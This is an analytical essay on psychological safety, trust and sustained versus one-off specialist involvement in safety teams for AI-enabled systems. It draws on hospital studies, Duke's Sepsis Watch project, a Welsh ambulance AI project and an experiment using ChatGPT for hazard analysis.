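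*The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement* also uses the number of reported incidents as an objective measure of patient safety. It covers a Japanese university hospital where 2,734 employees answered a questionnaire, 82.4% of those who received one. The number of reports measures how often staff filed them, and a department may have few because it is careful or because its staff hide incidents. The incidents also date from 2018 to 2020 and the questionnaire from 2021, so any relationship between the two could partly reflect how staff felt after the incidents.

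A team can do better by looking for failures without relying on anyone's willingness to speak. The Copenhagen researchers did this by comparing the model's alerts with confirmed cardiac arrests. A smaller project could audit a random sample of shifts and check how many of the failures it finds staff had already reported. Suppose staff report 50 failures in a month and the audit finds 40, ten of which staff had reported. The reporting share is then about 25%, so there were probably around 200 failures. If staff report 100 failures the next month and the audit shows a reporting share of 80%, the real number has fallen to about 125 even though reports have doubled. This works only if the audit is as likely to find an unreported failure as a reported one, which it may not be if the auditors rely on notes that the same staff wrote.

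Software that detects harm automatically might also help. David Bates of Harvard told the workshop that much of medicine's risk management still depends on spontaneous reports, and he was optimistic about such software. But people may behave differently when they know a machine is recording them. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University gave the example of students on an AI-based surgery course, who worried so much about recorded mistakes that they performed unnaturally and learned less. A log of every click in a control room could likewise make handlers more anxious to avoid blame than to help the caller. The log's designers should probably tell handlers in advance who will see it and what it will be used for.

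### Learning and performance in working teams

For her 1999 study, Edmondson moved from hospitals to a furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. Psych Safety's summary of the paper, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, reports that 427 members of 51 teams completed questionnaires. Two or three managers from outside each team rated how well it learned and performed. Edmondson defined learning as things people do, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and trying something new.

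Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in self-reported learning and 35% of the variation in the outside managers' ratings. The lower figure is more useful because, when the same people answer questions about their team's atmosphere and its habits, a good week can raise both scores. Psychological safety was statistically related to performance through learning, which fits the idea that openness helps only if a team acts on what it hears.

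The study also tested whether people admit errors more readily when they believe their team is capable of using the information. This belief made little additional difference once Edmondson accounted for psychological safety, contrary to her expectation. If the same is true of safety teams, reassuring members that their team is highly competent will do little to make them speak up. The result may differ where a team has the ability to fix a problem but not the authority, which is common in companies working to a launch date.

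Edmondson's interviews show what the psychological safety scores might mean in practice. Three publications teams had the same design and resources, but one scored 3.9 while the others scored 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the low-scoring team said that its leader did not want to know when things were going badly. She concluded from seven such cases that teams with poor psychological safety tended to stay that way without outside help, because members worried in private and never tested whether the worry was justified.

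All 51 teams worked for one company and answered the questions at about the same time, so the study could not show what caused what. Success, for example, may make people relaxed enough to admit mistakes. Edmondson also acknowledged that her data could not conclusively separate psychological safety from trust.

There is much more evidence on trust. *Trust and team performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found a correlation of 0.30 between trust within a team and its performance. If trust and performance scores both follow a bell curve, a team with above-average trust has about a 60% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The effect is modest, but the correlation is at least three times the average found for team diversity.

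The relationship between trust and performance remained after de Jong and colleagues allowed for the team's past performance and its trust in its leader. This makes it less likely that trust is merely a by-product of success, but can't rule it out, because a team may know it is doing well before anyone records the result. Correlations tend to be higher when researchers measure trust and performance at the same time, or ask the same people about both.

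The strength of the relationship depended on how much members relied on one another, how unequal their authority was and how much their skills differed. ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary for managers, explains that trust seemed to matter most where a small group made the decisions and least where people could work fairly independently. Agility Visual's *What is trust in teams?* adds that the relationship was stronger where skills differed more. A multi-disciplinary safety team has all three features. For example, a clinician cannot rerun the engineer's tests, so they must rely on the engineer's account of them more than another engineer would.

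Morrissette (2020), in *Trust and performance in business teams*, objects that earlier meta-analyses, including this one, combined very different organisations and counted outcomes such as innovativeness and satisfaction as team performance. This matters particularly for safety work, because a team that overlooks a hazard may finish early, feel satisfied and receive an excellent rating. Neither the furniture study nor the meta-analysis can distinguish such a team from one that finished early because there was little to find.

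### Whether open teams do less harm

Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, looked for a direct connection between psychological safety and harm to patients. They searched eight databases for studies that compared psychological safety with objective outcomes. Only nine of the 89 papers they read in full qualified, according to Psych Safety's summary of the review, *Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*. Eight of the nine were American, and 88.4% of the participants were nurses. The outcomes were too different to combine into one estimate, and some were counts of reports, which have the problem already described. Agreement about which papers should qualify was also poor, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers called the evidence equivocal.

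An earlier and broader review, *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting*, covers 62 papers from 19 countries. Ten of the studies inferred that low psychological safety had a negative effect on patient safety. Interviews cannot measure how many patients are harmed by fear on the ward, though interviewees may be right that it endangers them.

Individual studies are more encouraging. Pecci (2012) describes a survey of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals, which found that nurses were more likely to report errors if they felt safe admitting them to their supervisor. *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk the Safety Talk* (Infection Control Today, 2012) reports the researchers' conclusion that this led to a stronger commitment to safe practice and a lower error rate. *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing* (Chang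 and Mark, 2011) covered 279 nursing units in 146 randomly selected American hospitals. Units with a better climate for learning had fewer medication errors, the opposite of Edmondson's finding.

These results don't necessarily contradict Edmondson's. Openness can reduce the number of errors and increase the share that people report, so the number of reported errors can rise or fall. If a unit's staff report half of their errors, and a more open manager raises this to 60% while the number of errors falls by a quarter, the reported count falls by 10%. On a ward where the share rises from 20% to 80%, the reported count would double even if errors halved. A study of units that already report most of their errors is therefore more likely to find that openness goes with lower counts. Chance may also have affected Edmondson's result more, since she studied eight units and Chang and Mark studied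 279.

Neither the American comparison nor the Belgian survey assigned teams to an open or a secretive manager. Good managers may produce openness and, separately, arrange for enough staff and clear drug labels. Random assignment would help separate these explanations, and it is feasible. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) studied more than 500 teams and 4,300 employees at a global healthcare company. They encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings with their staff and randomly varied the topic. They found that meetings about employees' psychological needs increased psychological safety.

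This is good evidence that managers can change psychological safety with fairly little effort, but it doesn't show whether anyone is safer as a result. The company's psychologically safer teams also did better on innovation, performance and stability, but none of those measures harm. A similar experiment with safety teams would need to count something like planted faults that reach the final review, because real accidents are too rare to show a difference among a few dozen teams.

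The hospital findings may not apply directly to AI, where problems can be harder to notice. When a nurse finds the wrong drug hanging by a bed, any colleague can see the error and its danger. An engineer who suspects that the training data contain too few buses has a doubt about something that has not happened yet, and few colleagues could notice the problem. Silence may therefore do more harm in an AI team than on a ward, but speaking up may also achieve less, because the other members may not be able to tell a serious doubt from a trivial one. The hospital studies cannot show which effect is larger.

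Aviation has tried to measure openness directly instead of relying on accidents, which are now very rare in European commercial flying. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a 48-item questionnaire that 33 European states have used. Some items cover reporting and whether staff expect fair treatment afterwards. A neutral answer may mean that the person is unsure, would rather not say or finds that the question does not fit their job. The surveyors therefore follow the questionnaire with confidential workshops to find out what has been happening. A safety team for an AI-enabled system could do the same, although anonymity would be hard to guarantee in a team with only one nurse.

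Three experts then went through the questionnaire to judge how AI assistants in cockpits and control towers might affect this culture, and they identified both dangers and possible benefits. These are informed opinions about future systems, and the paper has no accident data to test them against. It also cites the two Boeing 737 Max accidents as a warning that a weakened safety culture can lead to disaster even in a company with excellent engineers and a good record.

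### When colleagues trust each other too much

Edmondson's 1996 paper opens with a patient recovering from heart surgery. An evening nurse noticed that the bag hanging by the bed contained lidocaine, which treats irregular heart rhythms, instead of heparin, which prevents clots. The patient had arrived on the unit more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient between the prescription and the discovery. Edmondson argues that failing to notice an error is as critical as making it.

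The story does not include the reason the others missed it. Each may have assumed that someone before them had checked the label. That would be reasonable to assume of good colleagues, and more trust would make the problem worse.

A calculation shows how quickly the protection disappears. Suppose that an engineer misses 20% of the faults in a data set, and that a colleague who checks the same data carefully would also miss 20%, independently. Together they miss 4%. If the colleague trusts the engineer and really checks only half of the time, the share they miss is

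0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.12

or 12%. The engineer may also become less careful, knowing that someone else will look. If the engineer's own miss rate rises to 30%, the pair misses 18% of the faults, which is hardly better than one careful person working alone. The safety case would still record two checks.

The positive correlation that de Jong and colleagues found doesn't show whether this happens. An average over thousands of teams can be positive even if trust stops helping, or starts to do damage, in the teams that have the most of it. The damage also wouldn't show up in their measure of performance if nobody discovered the faults. In the simulated intensive care ward, two junior doctors accepted an unsafe dose after a nurse encouraged them to, which is slight evidence that trust can do damage.

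Members of a safety team should trust each other's motives, because checking is easier when both sides can treat it as routine. If they doubt each other's motives, a request to see the raw data sounds like an accusation, and they will make fewer requests. Trust in competence should depend on the question. A clinician may have good reason to accept an engineer's calculation of an error rate but little reason to accept the same engineer's view of what a night shift is like. Psychological safety also helps, because a clinician who asks for evidence and an engineer who admits to having none both take a small risk in front of the team.

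Even people who feel entirely free to speak can't report a problem that none of them has noticed, which is one reason for an independent assessment. One of the furniture teams that Edmondson studied stained wood. When its members were worried about a part, they showed it to someone outside the team without saying what the worry was. If that person noticed the same flaw, the team had an independent second opinion. The engineer with the doubt about buses could similarly give a colleague from another project the list of vehicles in the training data and ask what is missing.

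## Sustained collaboration compared with one-off consultation

A colleague from another project can read the list of vehicles in an hour and may well notice that buses are missing. But if the company later retrains the model on different data, or sends its cars to a city with trams, the list will have new gaps that the colleague won't know about. Any one-off consultation has this weakness. A specialist who takes part for as long as the system keeps changing has more chances to notice a hazard, but also spends far more time on the project.

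### Hazards that arrive after the consultation

Hazards enter an AI-enabled system at different stages. New training data can leave out a group of patients, a retrained model can fail on cases the old one handled, and a redesigned screen can hide an alert. Even if the developers change nothing, the circumstances around the system change. Scientific American describes a hospital algorithm that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that doctors can talk to them about further treatment. During the covid-19 pandemic, its predictions became seven percentage points worse. The oncologist Ravi Parikh, who led the 2022 study that measured the decline, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with patients who needed one. A routine check revealed the problem, which no specialist could have found at the design stage because it didn't exist yet.

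A hypothetical example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose two new hazards arise each month in a 12-month project, 24 in all. Each time a human factors specialist reviews the system, they catch half of the hazards present.

| When the specialist reviews the system | Hazards the specialist could see | Hazards the specialist finds |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at month 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Once, at month 12 | 24 | 12 |
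| Every three months | 24 | About 18 |
| Every month | 24 | 22 |

If hazards arise at a steady rate over a 12-month project, specialists consulted only once, at month 3, can identify only a quarter of them. At month 12 they can identify them all, but by then the average hazard is six months old and the team may have built much of the system around it.

With monthly reviews, a new hazard waits half a month on average for its first review. Since each review has an even chance of catching it, it takes two reviews on average, which adds another month. The specialist therefore finds a hazard 1.5 months after it arises, on average, provided that the reviews continue after the launch. In general,

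average wait = T × (1/p − 1/2)

where T is the time between reviews and p is the chance that a review catches a hazard that is present. With reviews every three months, the average wait would be 4.5 months.

These figures overstate the benefit of monthly reviews for two reasons. First, many hazards are already present in the original idea for a system. If half of them existed on the first day and the rest arose evenly, the consultation at month 3 could cover 62.5% of them instead of 25%. Second, a specialist who overlooks a hazard once is likely to overlook it again. If reviews caught half of the hazards 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, the average catch rate would still be 50%, but the average wait would rise from 1.5 months to about five. More frequent reviews by the same specialist do little to catch hazards that the specialist rarely recognises.

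Twelve reviews take twelve times as much work as one, but doing all of that work at month 3 would not achieve the same result, because 18 of the 24 hazards would not have arisen yet.

### The Sepsis Watch team at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina is one of the few places where specialists have stayed with an AI project from the first proposal to daily use and published a detailed account of it. Their tool, Sepsis Watch, estimates every hour how likely adults in the emergency department are to develop sepsis. It does not recommend doses, unlike the dosing models that York and Imperial examined. A nurse from the rapid response team, which treats deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, monitors the patients on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about anyone who has sepsis or is at high risk. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. The nurse then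 tracks the treatment bundle, a set of tests and treatments that staff should complete, some within three hours and others within six.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that frontline clinicians proposed the sepsis project in October 2015. Work began in April 2016 as a 12-month pilot, but the hospital did not switch the tool on until 5 November 2018. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) lists the team's members as nurses, physicians from several specialties, informaticians, statisticians, data engineers, solution architects and user interface designers. The list includes no safety engineer or human factors specialist. The team also regularly consulted advisers on clinical research and health care regulation, so it combined lasting membership with consultation.

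*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the workflow for a sepsis model while the model was still under development. An earlier warning system had sent staff so many alerts that they grew tired of them, and it had not improved patients' outcomes. The clinicians therefore suggested sending the new alerts to the rapid response nurses instead of the busy frontline staff. They also had to decide what the model should count as sepsis, because doctors have no single accepted definition. If the engineers had finished the model first, the clinicians could have commented only on how to use it.

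Before the launch, the team ran the tool on live data for three months without showing the results to the staff treating patients. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold for an alert, and the team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. The team kept making changes, including after the launch:

| Stage | What the team noticed | What it changed |
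|---|---|---|
| Choice of users | Earlier alerts had exhausted frontline staff | Sent the alerts to rapid response nurses |
| Development of the app | A "snooze" function kept some patients off the screen for 12 hours | Made every patient visible at all times |
| Silent running | The format of some data had changed | Matched the data to the model's inputs again, with clinicians checking the result |
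| After launch | Reminders about treatment went to a charge nurse, who had to pass them on | Had the rapid response nurse call the patient's own nurse |
| After launch | Nurses were using a paper form alongside the app | Allowed comments on every patient and raised the limit from 80 to 200 characters |

A specialist who advised only in the summer of 2016 could have helped choose the users, but could not have seen the other problems. The clearest example is that reminders needed to reach the person who would give the antibiotic. This became clear only during real shifts, because sending them all to one charge nurse looks efficient on a diagram.

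The Duke papers describe these changes as improvements to the workflow. They do not call the problems hazards or report that any harmed a patient, though a reminder that gets stuck with a charge nurse could delay treatment. A team might also learn about such problems without long-standing clinical members. Duke's nurses could report problems through a two-minute tablet survey, which any supplier could provide. But a complaint is useful only if someone understands it and can change the system. At Duke, the first person to use the tool on a shift was a nurse who had helped design it, and a committee of nurses, doctors and administrators approved each change.

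The hospital estimated the staff time at about 8,000 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. The estimate leaves out the many students and trainee doctors who took part. It covers the whole project, including the software, and does not separate out the time spent on collaboration. In the last four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between rapid response nurses and emergency doctors, who had previously had little contact with each other.

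### Nurses' hidden work, and the researchers who noticed it

This preparation did not remove all the friction. Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*, the publisher's summary of a 2020 study by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, describes how the new tool disrupted relationships in the hospital, which nurses then had to repair. Royer (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, a longer summary of the same study, explains why the phone calls were awkward. Nurses were calling doctors about a possible diagnosis, which reversed the usual hierarchy, and they had not seen the patient. Managers thought the emergency department was the best place to catch sepsis, but the doctors there did not consider that their priority, and some felt that the tool interfered with their judgement.

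According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, which introduces a talk with a nurse practitioner and the project's manager, the nurses found ways of presenting the risk scores that were less likely to annoy the doctors. They also used what they knew about the doctors' schedules. The system depends on this work, but measures of the model's accuracy don't capture it. If another hospital installed the same app and gave the tablet to newly hired nurses, doctors might ignore more of the calls. A safety case for that hospital would need evidence about the calls as well as the model, and the team probably wouldn't know to collect evidence about the calls unless a nurse had told them how the calls worked in practice.

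Social scientists helped to reveal this work. An independently funded anthropologist carried out 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation during the project. Duke also set up studies with two social science institutes. Early findings showed that statistics persuaded managers, whereas individual patients' cases mattered more to frontline clinicians. The team therefore developed reports on individual patients for the doctors and nurses who had treated them.

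Supporters of "embedded ethics" would give an ethicist a similar place in an AI project, so that ethical questions come up while the team can still change the design. At Duke, according to Sendak and colleagues, the team called Sepsis Watch a tool and did not use the term "artificial intelligence" in any communication or presentation. This may have prevented needless alarm, but an ethicist could reasonably ask whether staff should know what kind of system is producing the warnings. The Duke studies did not test embedded ethics, since nobody compared the project with one that lacked social scientists. Elish co-wrote both Duke papers, so her account does not come from a complete outsider.

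### What happened to patients

There is much less evidence about the effect on patients than about the team. Sendak and colleagues state that their paper contains no data on clinical impact. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports preliminary figures that the project's manager, Will Ratliff, gave at a conference in 2019. Staff completed the treatment bundle for 28% of patients with sepsis between 2016 and the third quarter of 2018, and for 63% over the next two quarters, which include the launch.

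The hospital had no control group, so the increase of 35 percentage points, though impressive, may have had other causes. The hospital was already trying to improve, and American hospitals' results on this measure were about to be published. The starting point also depends heavily on the definition used. In the six months to August 2018, 50.9% of the 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. This measure differs from Ratliff's, so the two figures can't be compared directly. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, cites two of Duke's figures from before the launch as evidence of improvement.

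Bundle completion also does not measure survival. The formal evaluation of Sepsis Watch was to compare deaths, intensive care admissions and length of stay before and after the launch. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019. Yet in 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a study of a different model, claimed to be the first to link prospective use of a deep-learning model with better patient-centred outcomes in sepsis. If that is correct, nobody had published such a result for Sepsis Watch by then. After the other model was introduced in two emergency departments, bundle compliance rose by 5.0 percentage points and in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 points. This was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain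 part of the result.

Elish and Watkins also suggest that regular calls from a nurse at Duke may have kept sepsis in the doctors' minds, and that this may have improved care more than the model's predictions did. In that case, the hospital could have achieved some of the benefit through phone calls without AI. The result would still be good for patients, but it would be weak evidence that the team had built a better model.

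### A bought model and a local team

Most hospitals can't spend 8,000 hours on their own model, but they can buy one, for example from Epic, which supplies Duke's electronic health records and also offers a sepsis warning system. A supplier may have worked closely with clinicians, but those at the hospital that buys the product usually had no part in its design.

A hospital that buys an AI model may know little about how well it works. Mayo Clinic Platform, part of an American hospital group, quotes a warning about proprietary hospital models whose performance documents are confidential and not peer reviewed. Hundreds of hospitals had begun using such models, partly because they were easy to add to the records system, but the documents might not reflect how the models performed in practice. A hospital that relies on the supplier's figures is in effect relying on a one-off consultation with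 someone who has never seen its patients.

Hospitals can also form a team around a bought model, so contrasting the failures of bought models with the Duke story is not enough to show that sustained collaboration works. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, written by people who introduced Epic's warning system, describes how they first studied every step and person involved in responding to sepsis. Over five months, they randomly assigned about 600 patients to standard care or to the same care with the warning system. The system notified pharmacists, which shortened the time to antibiotics, and the implementers decided that it would be unethical to keep withholding it. They were judging their own project, and stopping a trial when the results look good tends to exaggerate the benefit. Even so, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than Duke's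 comparison over time.

Both groups of patients were in the same organisation with the same staff, so the trial tested the warning system rather than the teamwork around it. Comparing Duke with a hospital that simply switched on Epic's model would not isolate the teamwork either, because the hospitals would also differ in their patients, staffing, definition of sepsis and model. The published results might not measure the same thing. Outside tests of a model usually measure how many cases it detects, while Duke reported how many patients received the full treatment, and a hospital could score high on one measure and low on the other.

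A fair test would give the same model to several dozen hospitals and randomly assign half to have a lasting local team and half to receive one visit from a specialist. Sendak and colleagues suggest using their data to recruit sites for a trial that randomises whole hospitals, but that trial would compare Sepsis Watch with ordinary care, so it would not show whether lasting teams work better than single visits.

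### Twenty-two projects and an ambulance service

The York review gives a broader view of how AI developers involve other people. It covers 22 demonstration projects, from fruit-picking robots to satellites that detect wildfires. These appear to be most of the programme, which had 26 projects and over £5.5 million of investment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*.

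Preston and colleagues found that engaging stakeholders was one of the most common human-centred practices. One project surveyed medical staff, carers and possible users about a robot for assisted living. Another brought together a panel to discuss unmanned ships, and a third asked manufacturers questions based on the stages of AMLAS. These are useful ways to collect opinions, but survey respondents can comment only on what the researchers thought to ask, and they may never see how the researchers used their answers.

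The ambulance project was the only one to apply a method for studying the whole work system. It used the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, which also covers the external environment, to see how the parts of the system affect each other. For example, an alert might lead a call handler to ask a few more questions, which helps that caller but could make the next caller wait longer on a night with too few staff. A survey about whether handlers liked the alert would probably miss this effect.

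"Only one" may make the other projects sound more careless than they were. At least three of them, on road vehicles, quarrying and factory robots, used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers people's actions as well as the machine's. Preston and colleagues also judged the projects afterwards, and although they write that the fruit-picking project could have missed hazards because it was unclear whether it had considered the full system, they do not identify any that it missed. Mark Sujan, one of the reviewers, was also the human factors expert on the ambulance project, so he was partly assessing his own work.

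That project began when Nigel Rees, head of research at the Welsh Ambulance Service, heard about the Copenhagen system at a conference and contacted Sujan. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Nigel Rees case study*, the team reviewed safety reports, examined data and code, and interviewed call takers. It also drew what Preston and colleagues call a "people map" of everyone who had a role or an interest in the system. The ambulance service, the academics and the supplier, Corti, worked together on AI, data and information governance.

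The team's most important discovery was arguably that the existing legal arrangements for sharing patient data were not sufficient for practical deployment. An engineer adapting the model to Welsh calls could have spent months on the work before finding this out. Rees says that safety has improved at the service, but the case study gives no measurement of it. The service had not deployed the AI when the case study appeared, so the AI cannot have caused any improvement.

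### Repeated exchanges with a language model

One experiment directly compared single and repeated exchanges, although the adviser was a language model. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to carry out STPA on an automatic emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand. They compared its lists of unsafe actions, such as braking too late, with lists that human experts had published.

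| Way of working | Exchanges | Unsafe actions found | Experts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request for the whole analysis | 1 | Some new ones, but not all of those on the experts' lists | Low |
| Instructions at each step, without examining the answers | 5–6 | All of those on the experts' lists, and more | Medium |
| Experts examine each answer before asking the next question | 5–6 | The most | High |

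The last two arrangements had about the same number of exchanges, so the additional gain came from people reading the answers and using their own knowledge to decide what to ask next. This resembles the difference between a specialist who sends comments every month and one who discusses them with the team.

The resemblance is limited. Neither system changed during the experiment, so the study tested the effect of giving each analysis more attention, not of having someone present when a new hazard appeared. The most successful arrangement also took the most skill and time, and human experts could have found more if they had spent those extra hours on the analysis themselves. Unlike a human team member, a language model doesn't risk offending colleagues or build up trust with them over a year. Qi and colleagues studied only two systems and one version of ChatGPT, which newer models have long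 surpassed. Their judgement of which unsafe actions were correct also depended on the experts' backgrounds, although two independent teams checked the results.

### Whether early discovery is cheaper

The Duke project suggests that the cost of correcting a fault depends on the fault, and may depend more on how much the team has built on the mistaken decision than on how long ago it made the decision. Raising the limit on comments from 80 to 200 characters is cheap at any time. But if the team had discovered after launch that rapid response nurses were the wrong people to receive the alerts, it would have had to train a new group, negotiate with another department and probably redesign the app. Supporters of early involvement often claim that a fault costs many times more to correct after release than during design. If this were true of every fault, a specialist who stayed on a project would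 often save more money than they cost.

Some late corrections to machine learning models are fairly easy. The York team reduced sudden dose changes in a published sepsis model by adding an input and a penalty and retraining it. The retrained model still needed testing, and a hospital that had already installed the old one would have had to replace it and tell its doctors. Other mistakes are much harder to correct. If nobody recorded when nurses changed a pump, retraining cannot recover the missing times.

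A rough calculation shows when time savings alone would justify sustained collaboration. Suppose monthly reviews take 11 more days of a specialist's time than a single consultation, and find ten hazards earlier, each of which takes one day to correct at that stage. If a late correction takes a day and a half, the reviews save five days of correction work, which is less than the 11 extra days they require. If a late correction takes three days, they save 20 days, which is more than enough. A manager who promises savings without knowing these figures may struggle to defend the specialist's place on the team if the savings do not appear.

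The calculation also leaves out the people exposed to the hazard until it is corrected. A wrong telephone number for the emergency doctor would take a minute to correct in the first week or the fiftieth, but until then patients might wait longer for antibiotics. If sustained collaboration prevents enough harm, it could be worth paying for even if late corrections cost no more than early ones.

### When a consultation is enough

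A specialist can answer some questions in an afternoon. The Duke team needed to know whether regulators would treat Sepsis Watch as decision support or as a diagnostic medical device. An expert can settle this mostly from a description of what the tool does and who makes the decision. A regulatory specialist would have had little reason to attend meetings about the screen layout. But nobody could have told from a description alone whether emergency doctors would act on a nurse's call.

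A narrow question also tends to get a more relevant answer, but a less complete one. When Qi and colleagues gave ChatGPT a question worded specifically for the hazard method, the share of correct answers was about six percentage points higher than with a general set of instructions, but it correctly identified 1.5 fewer unsafe actions per question on average. People may well respond differently, but the same risk exists with a consultant. If a team asks a security specialist whether the login is strong enough, it will probably get a good answer about the login and may hear nothing about the unlocked tablet at the nurses' station.

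The other good reason to use one-off consultation is that specialists are scarce. Suppose an organisation has 12 projects like the invented one above, each with 24 hazards, and a single human factors specialist who can spare 12 days a year. If the specialist spends one day a month on one project, they find 22 of its hazards and none in the other 11 projects. If they spend one day on each project at month 6, they find six hazards in each, or 72 in total. Even if they visit at month 3 instead, they find 36. The specialist finds fewer hazards per day with each further review of the same project, so dividing their time among projects can do more good overall.

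This changes if one project is much more dangerous than the others. If each hazard in an ambulance system causes ten times as much harm as a hazard in any of 11 office tools, finding 22 hazards in the ambulance system counts for as much as finding 220 in the tools. The hazards found by visiting each project once, at month 6, would count for only 126. The organisation would do better to keep the specialist on the ambulance project and accept that the office tools get less attention.

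If a team can consult a specialist only once, the advice will stay useful for longer if the specialist writes down the assumptions behind it and the changes that would make it out of date. In Duke's case, the regulatory advice might hold only as long as a doctor confirms each patient's treatment. If the team later let the tool order blood tests automatically, it would know to ask again. Someone on the team still has to remember the note and recognise the change. This is easier if the note describes events they would notice, such as a new type of user or a second hospital, rather than a general increase in risk.

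## Organising the team: time, authority and independence

Every specialist who joins a team takes up some of the other members' time. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people make 10 pairs and 12 people make 66. Suppose each pair needs 15 minutes a week to keep up with each other's work. Each member would spend an hour a week on this in a team of five, and two and three-quarter hours in a team of 12. That adds up to five working hours a week for the smaller team and 33 for the larger one.

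Teams save time by meeting as a group, but they need an hour when everyone is free. If each person is free for half of a 40-hour week, and their free hours are unrelated, five people will share about one free hour a week, and twelve will share about one every two years. Real teams do better because they book meetings in advance, though members who work rotating shifts, such as nurses, will still miss some.

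### Working across organisations

Members of a safety team often have different employers as well as different professions, and the different employers may cause more problems. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities coordinated their work less and achieved less in new knowledge, tools and trained students. The lack of coordination statistically explained the poorer results. Projects did better when they clearly divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge between investigators.

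An earlier study by the same two researchers looked at disciplines and universities separately in 62 projects. According to NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a reading list with abstracts, projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but projects whose leaders came from more universities reported fewer. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped slightly.

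In 2008, Cummings and Kiesler analysed 3,911 pairs of collaborators and found that distance and disciplinary differences weakened working relationships. Both effects were smaller if the two people had already worked on a project together, which is another reason to keep a team together from one project to the next.

All of this evidence comes from academic research, and none of it measures whether teams found or missed hazards. Projects that involve many universities may also be more ambitious, which could explain some of their difficulties. Still, the findings fit the Welsh ambulance project, which ran into legal problems with sharing patient data.

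Other obstacles are more mundane. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) points out that the way employers license software may prevent people at a university and a company from setting up a shared message board, even if they all have the same software. Guest accounts would solve that problem. The report also cites a study in which complex data security requirements hindered work between university researchers and their clinical partners.

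An earlier National Academies report, from 2015, recommended that dispersed teams give some tasks to semi-independent units at each site, so that people don't have to communicate constantly. In the ambulance project, the supplier could test the speech model while the service's own staff observed night shifts. But neither group might examine the point where their work meets, such as what a handler does when the model fails to understand a caller. The team would still need joint meetings about the alerts.

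The 2025 report adds several practices for the team itself, including a written charter, a shared language and regular debriefs on what went well and badly. Much of this advice comes from research on teams in general because, as the National Academies acknowledge, few studies have looked specifically at science teams.

Training seems to help with some problems more than others. In one study described by the National Academies, university staff from several disciplines attended a workshop over two half-days. Afterwards, they rated themselves as more ready to collaborate and their behaviour showed more trust, but they were no clearer about roles, goals or processes. Similar training may help members of a safety team get on better but leave them unsure who can delay a launch.

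### Scarce specialists and unpaid time

Health care organisations have few people who understand both clinical work and AI. Health Education England, which was responsible for training NHS staff, proposed sharing them between hospitals. Under its guidance on multi-disciplinary teams for AI, last reviewed in 2023, each hospital would have a project team for a particular tool, and a shared team would advise several hospitals. The shared team could include people with experience of evaluating, buying and monitoring AI.

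If one hospital discovered that its data agreement didn't cover a new tool, the shared team could warn the others before they made the same mistake. But its members would know less about each hospital than the local staff, so they could easily miss, for example, a delay in updating a patient's medication record. The proposal came from interviews, and the guidance gives no figures on what such teams cost or achieve. The interviewees also said the NHS would have to change its structure before hospitals could share staff in this way.

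Clinicians' time is another difficulty. A nurse who attends a two-hour meeting 46 weeks a year spends 92 hours on it, or about two and a half weeks of full-time work. If nobody pays for a replacement on the ward, the nurse's colleagues must do the extra work or the nurse must attend on days off. The nurse may then stop coming, and the team would lose the person most likely to know what happens at the bedside. Project accounts can leave out such costs, as Duke's estimate for Sepsis Watch did with trainee doctors' time.

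The National Academies recommend that research funders let projects pay team members who are not scientists for their time, and that funders also cover meetings, travel and team-building. A hospital that buys an AI product could do the same by including in the project budget the cost of replacement staff for, say, a nurse who joins the team. A manager would then see how much it costs to involve the nurse and could decide whether to pay it.

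### Careers within one discipline

Specialists may also have good professional reasons not to join a team. According to the National Academies, research institutions give most weight to first or last authorship of a paper, and members of science teams worry that promotion committees may not recognise joint work and that the leading journals in their own field won't publish it. A human factors researcher might spend two years on an ambulance project and end up as the sixth of 12 authors on a paper in a medical journal.

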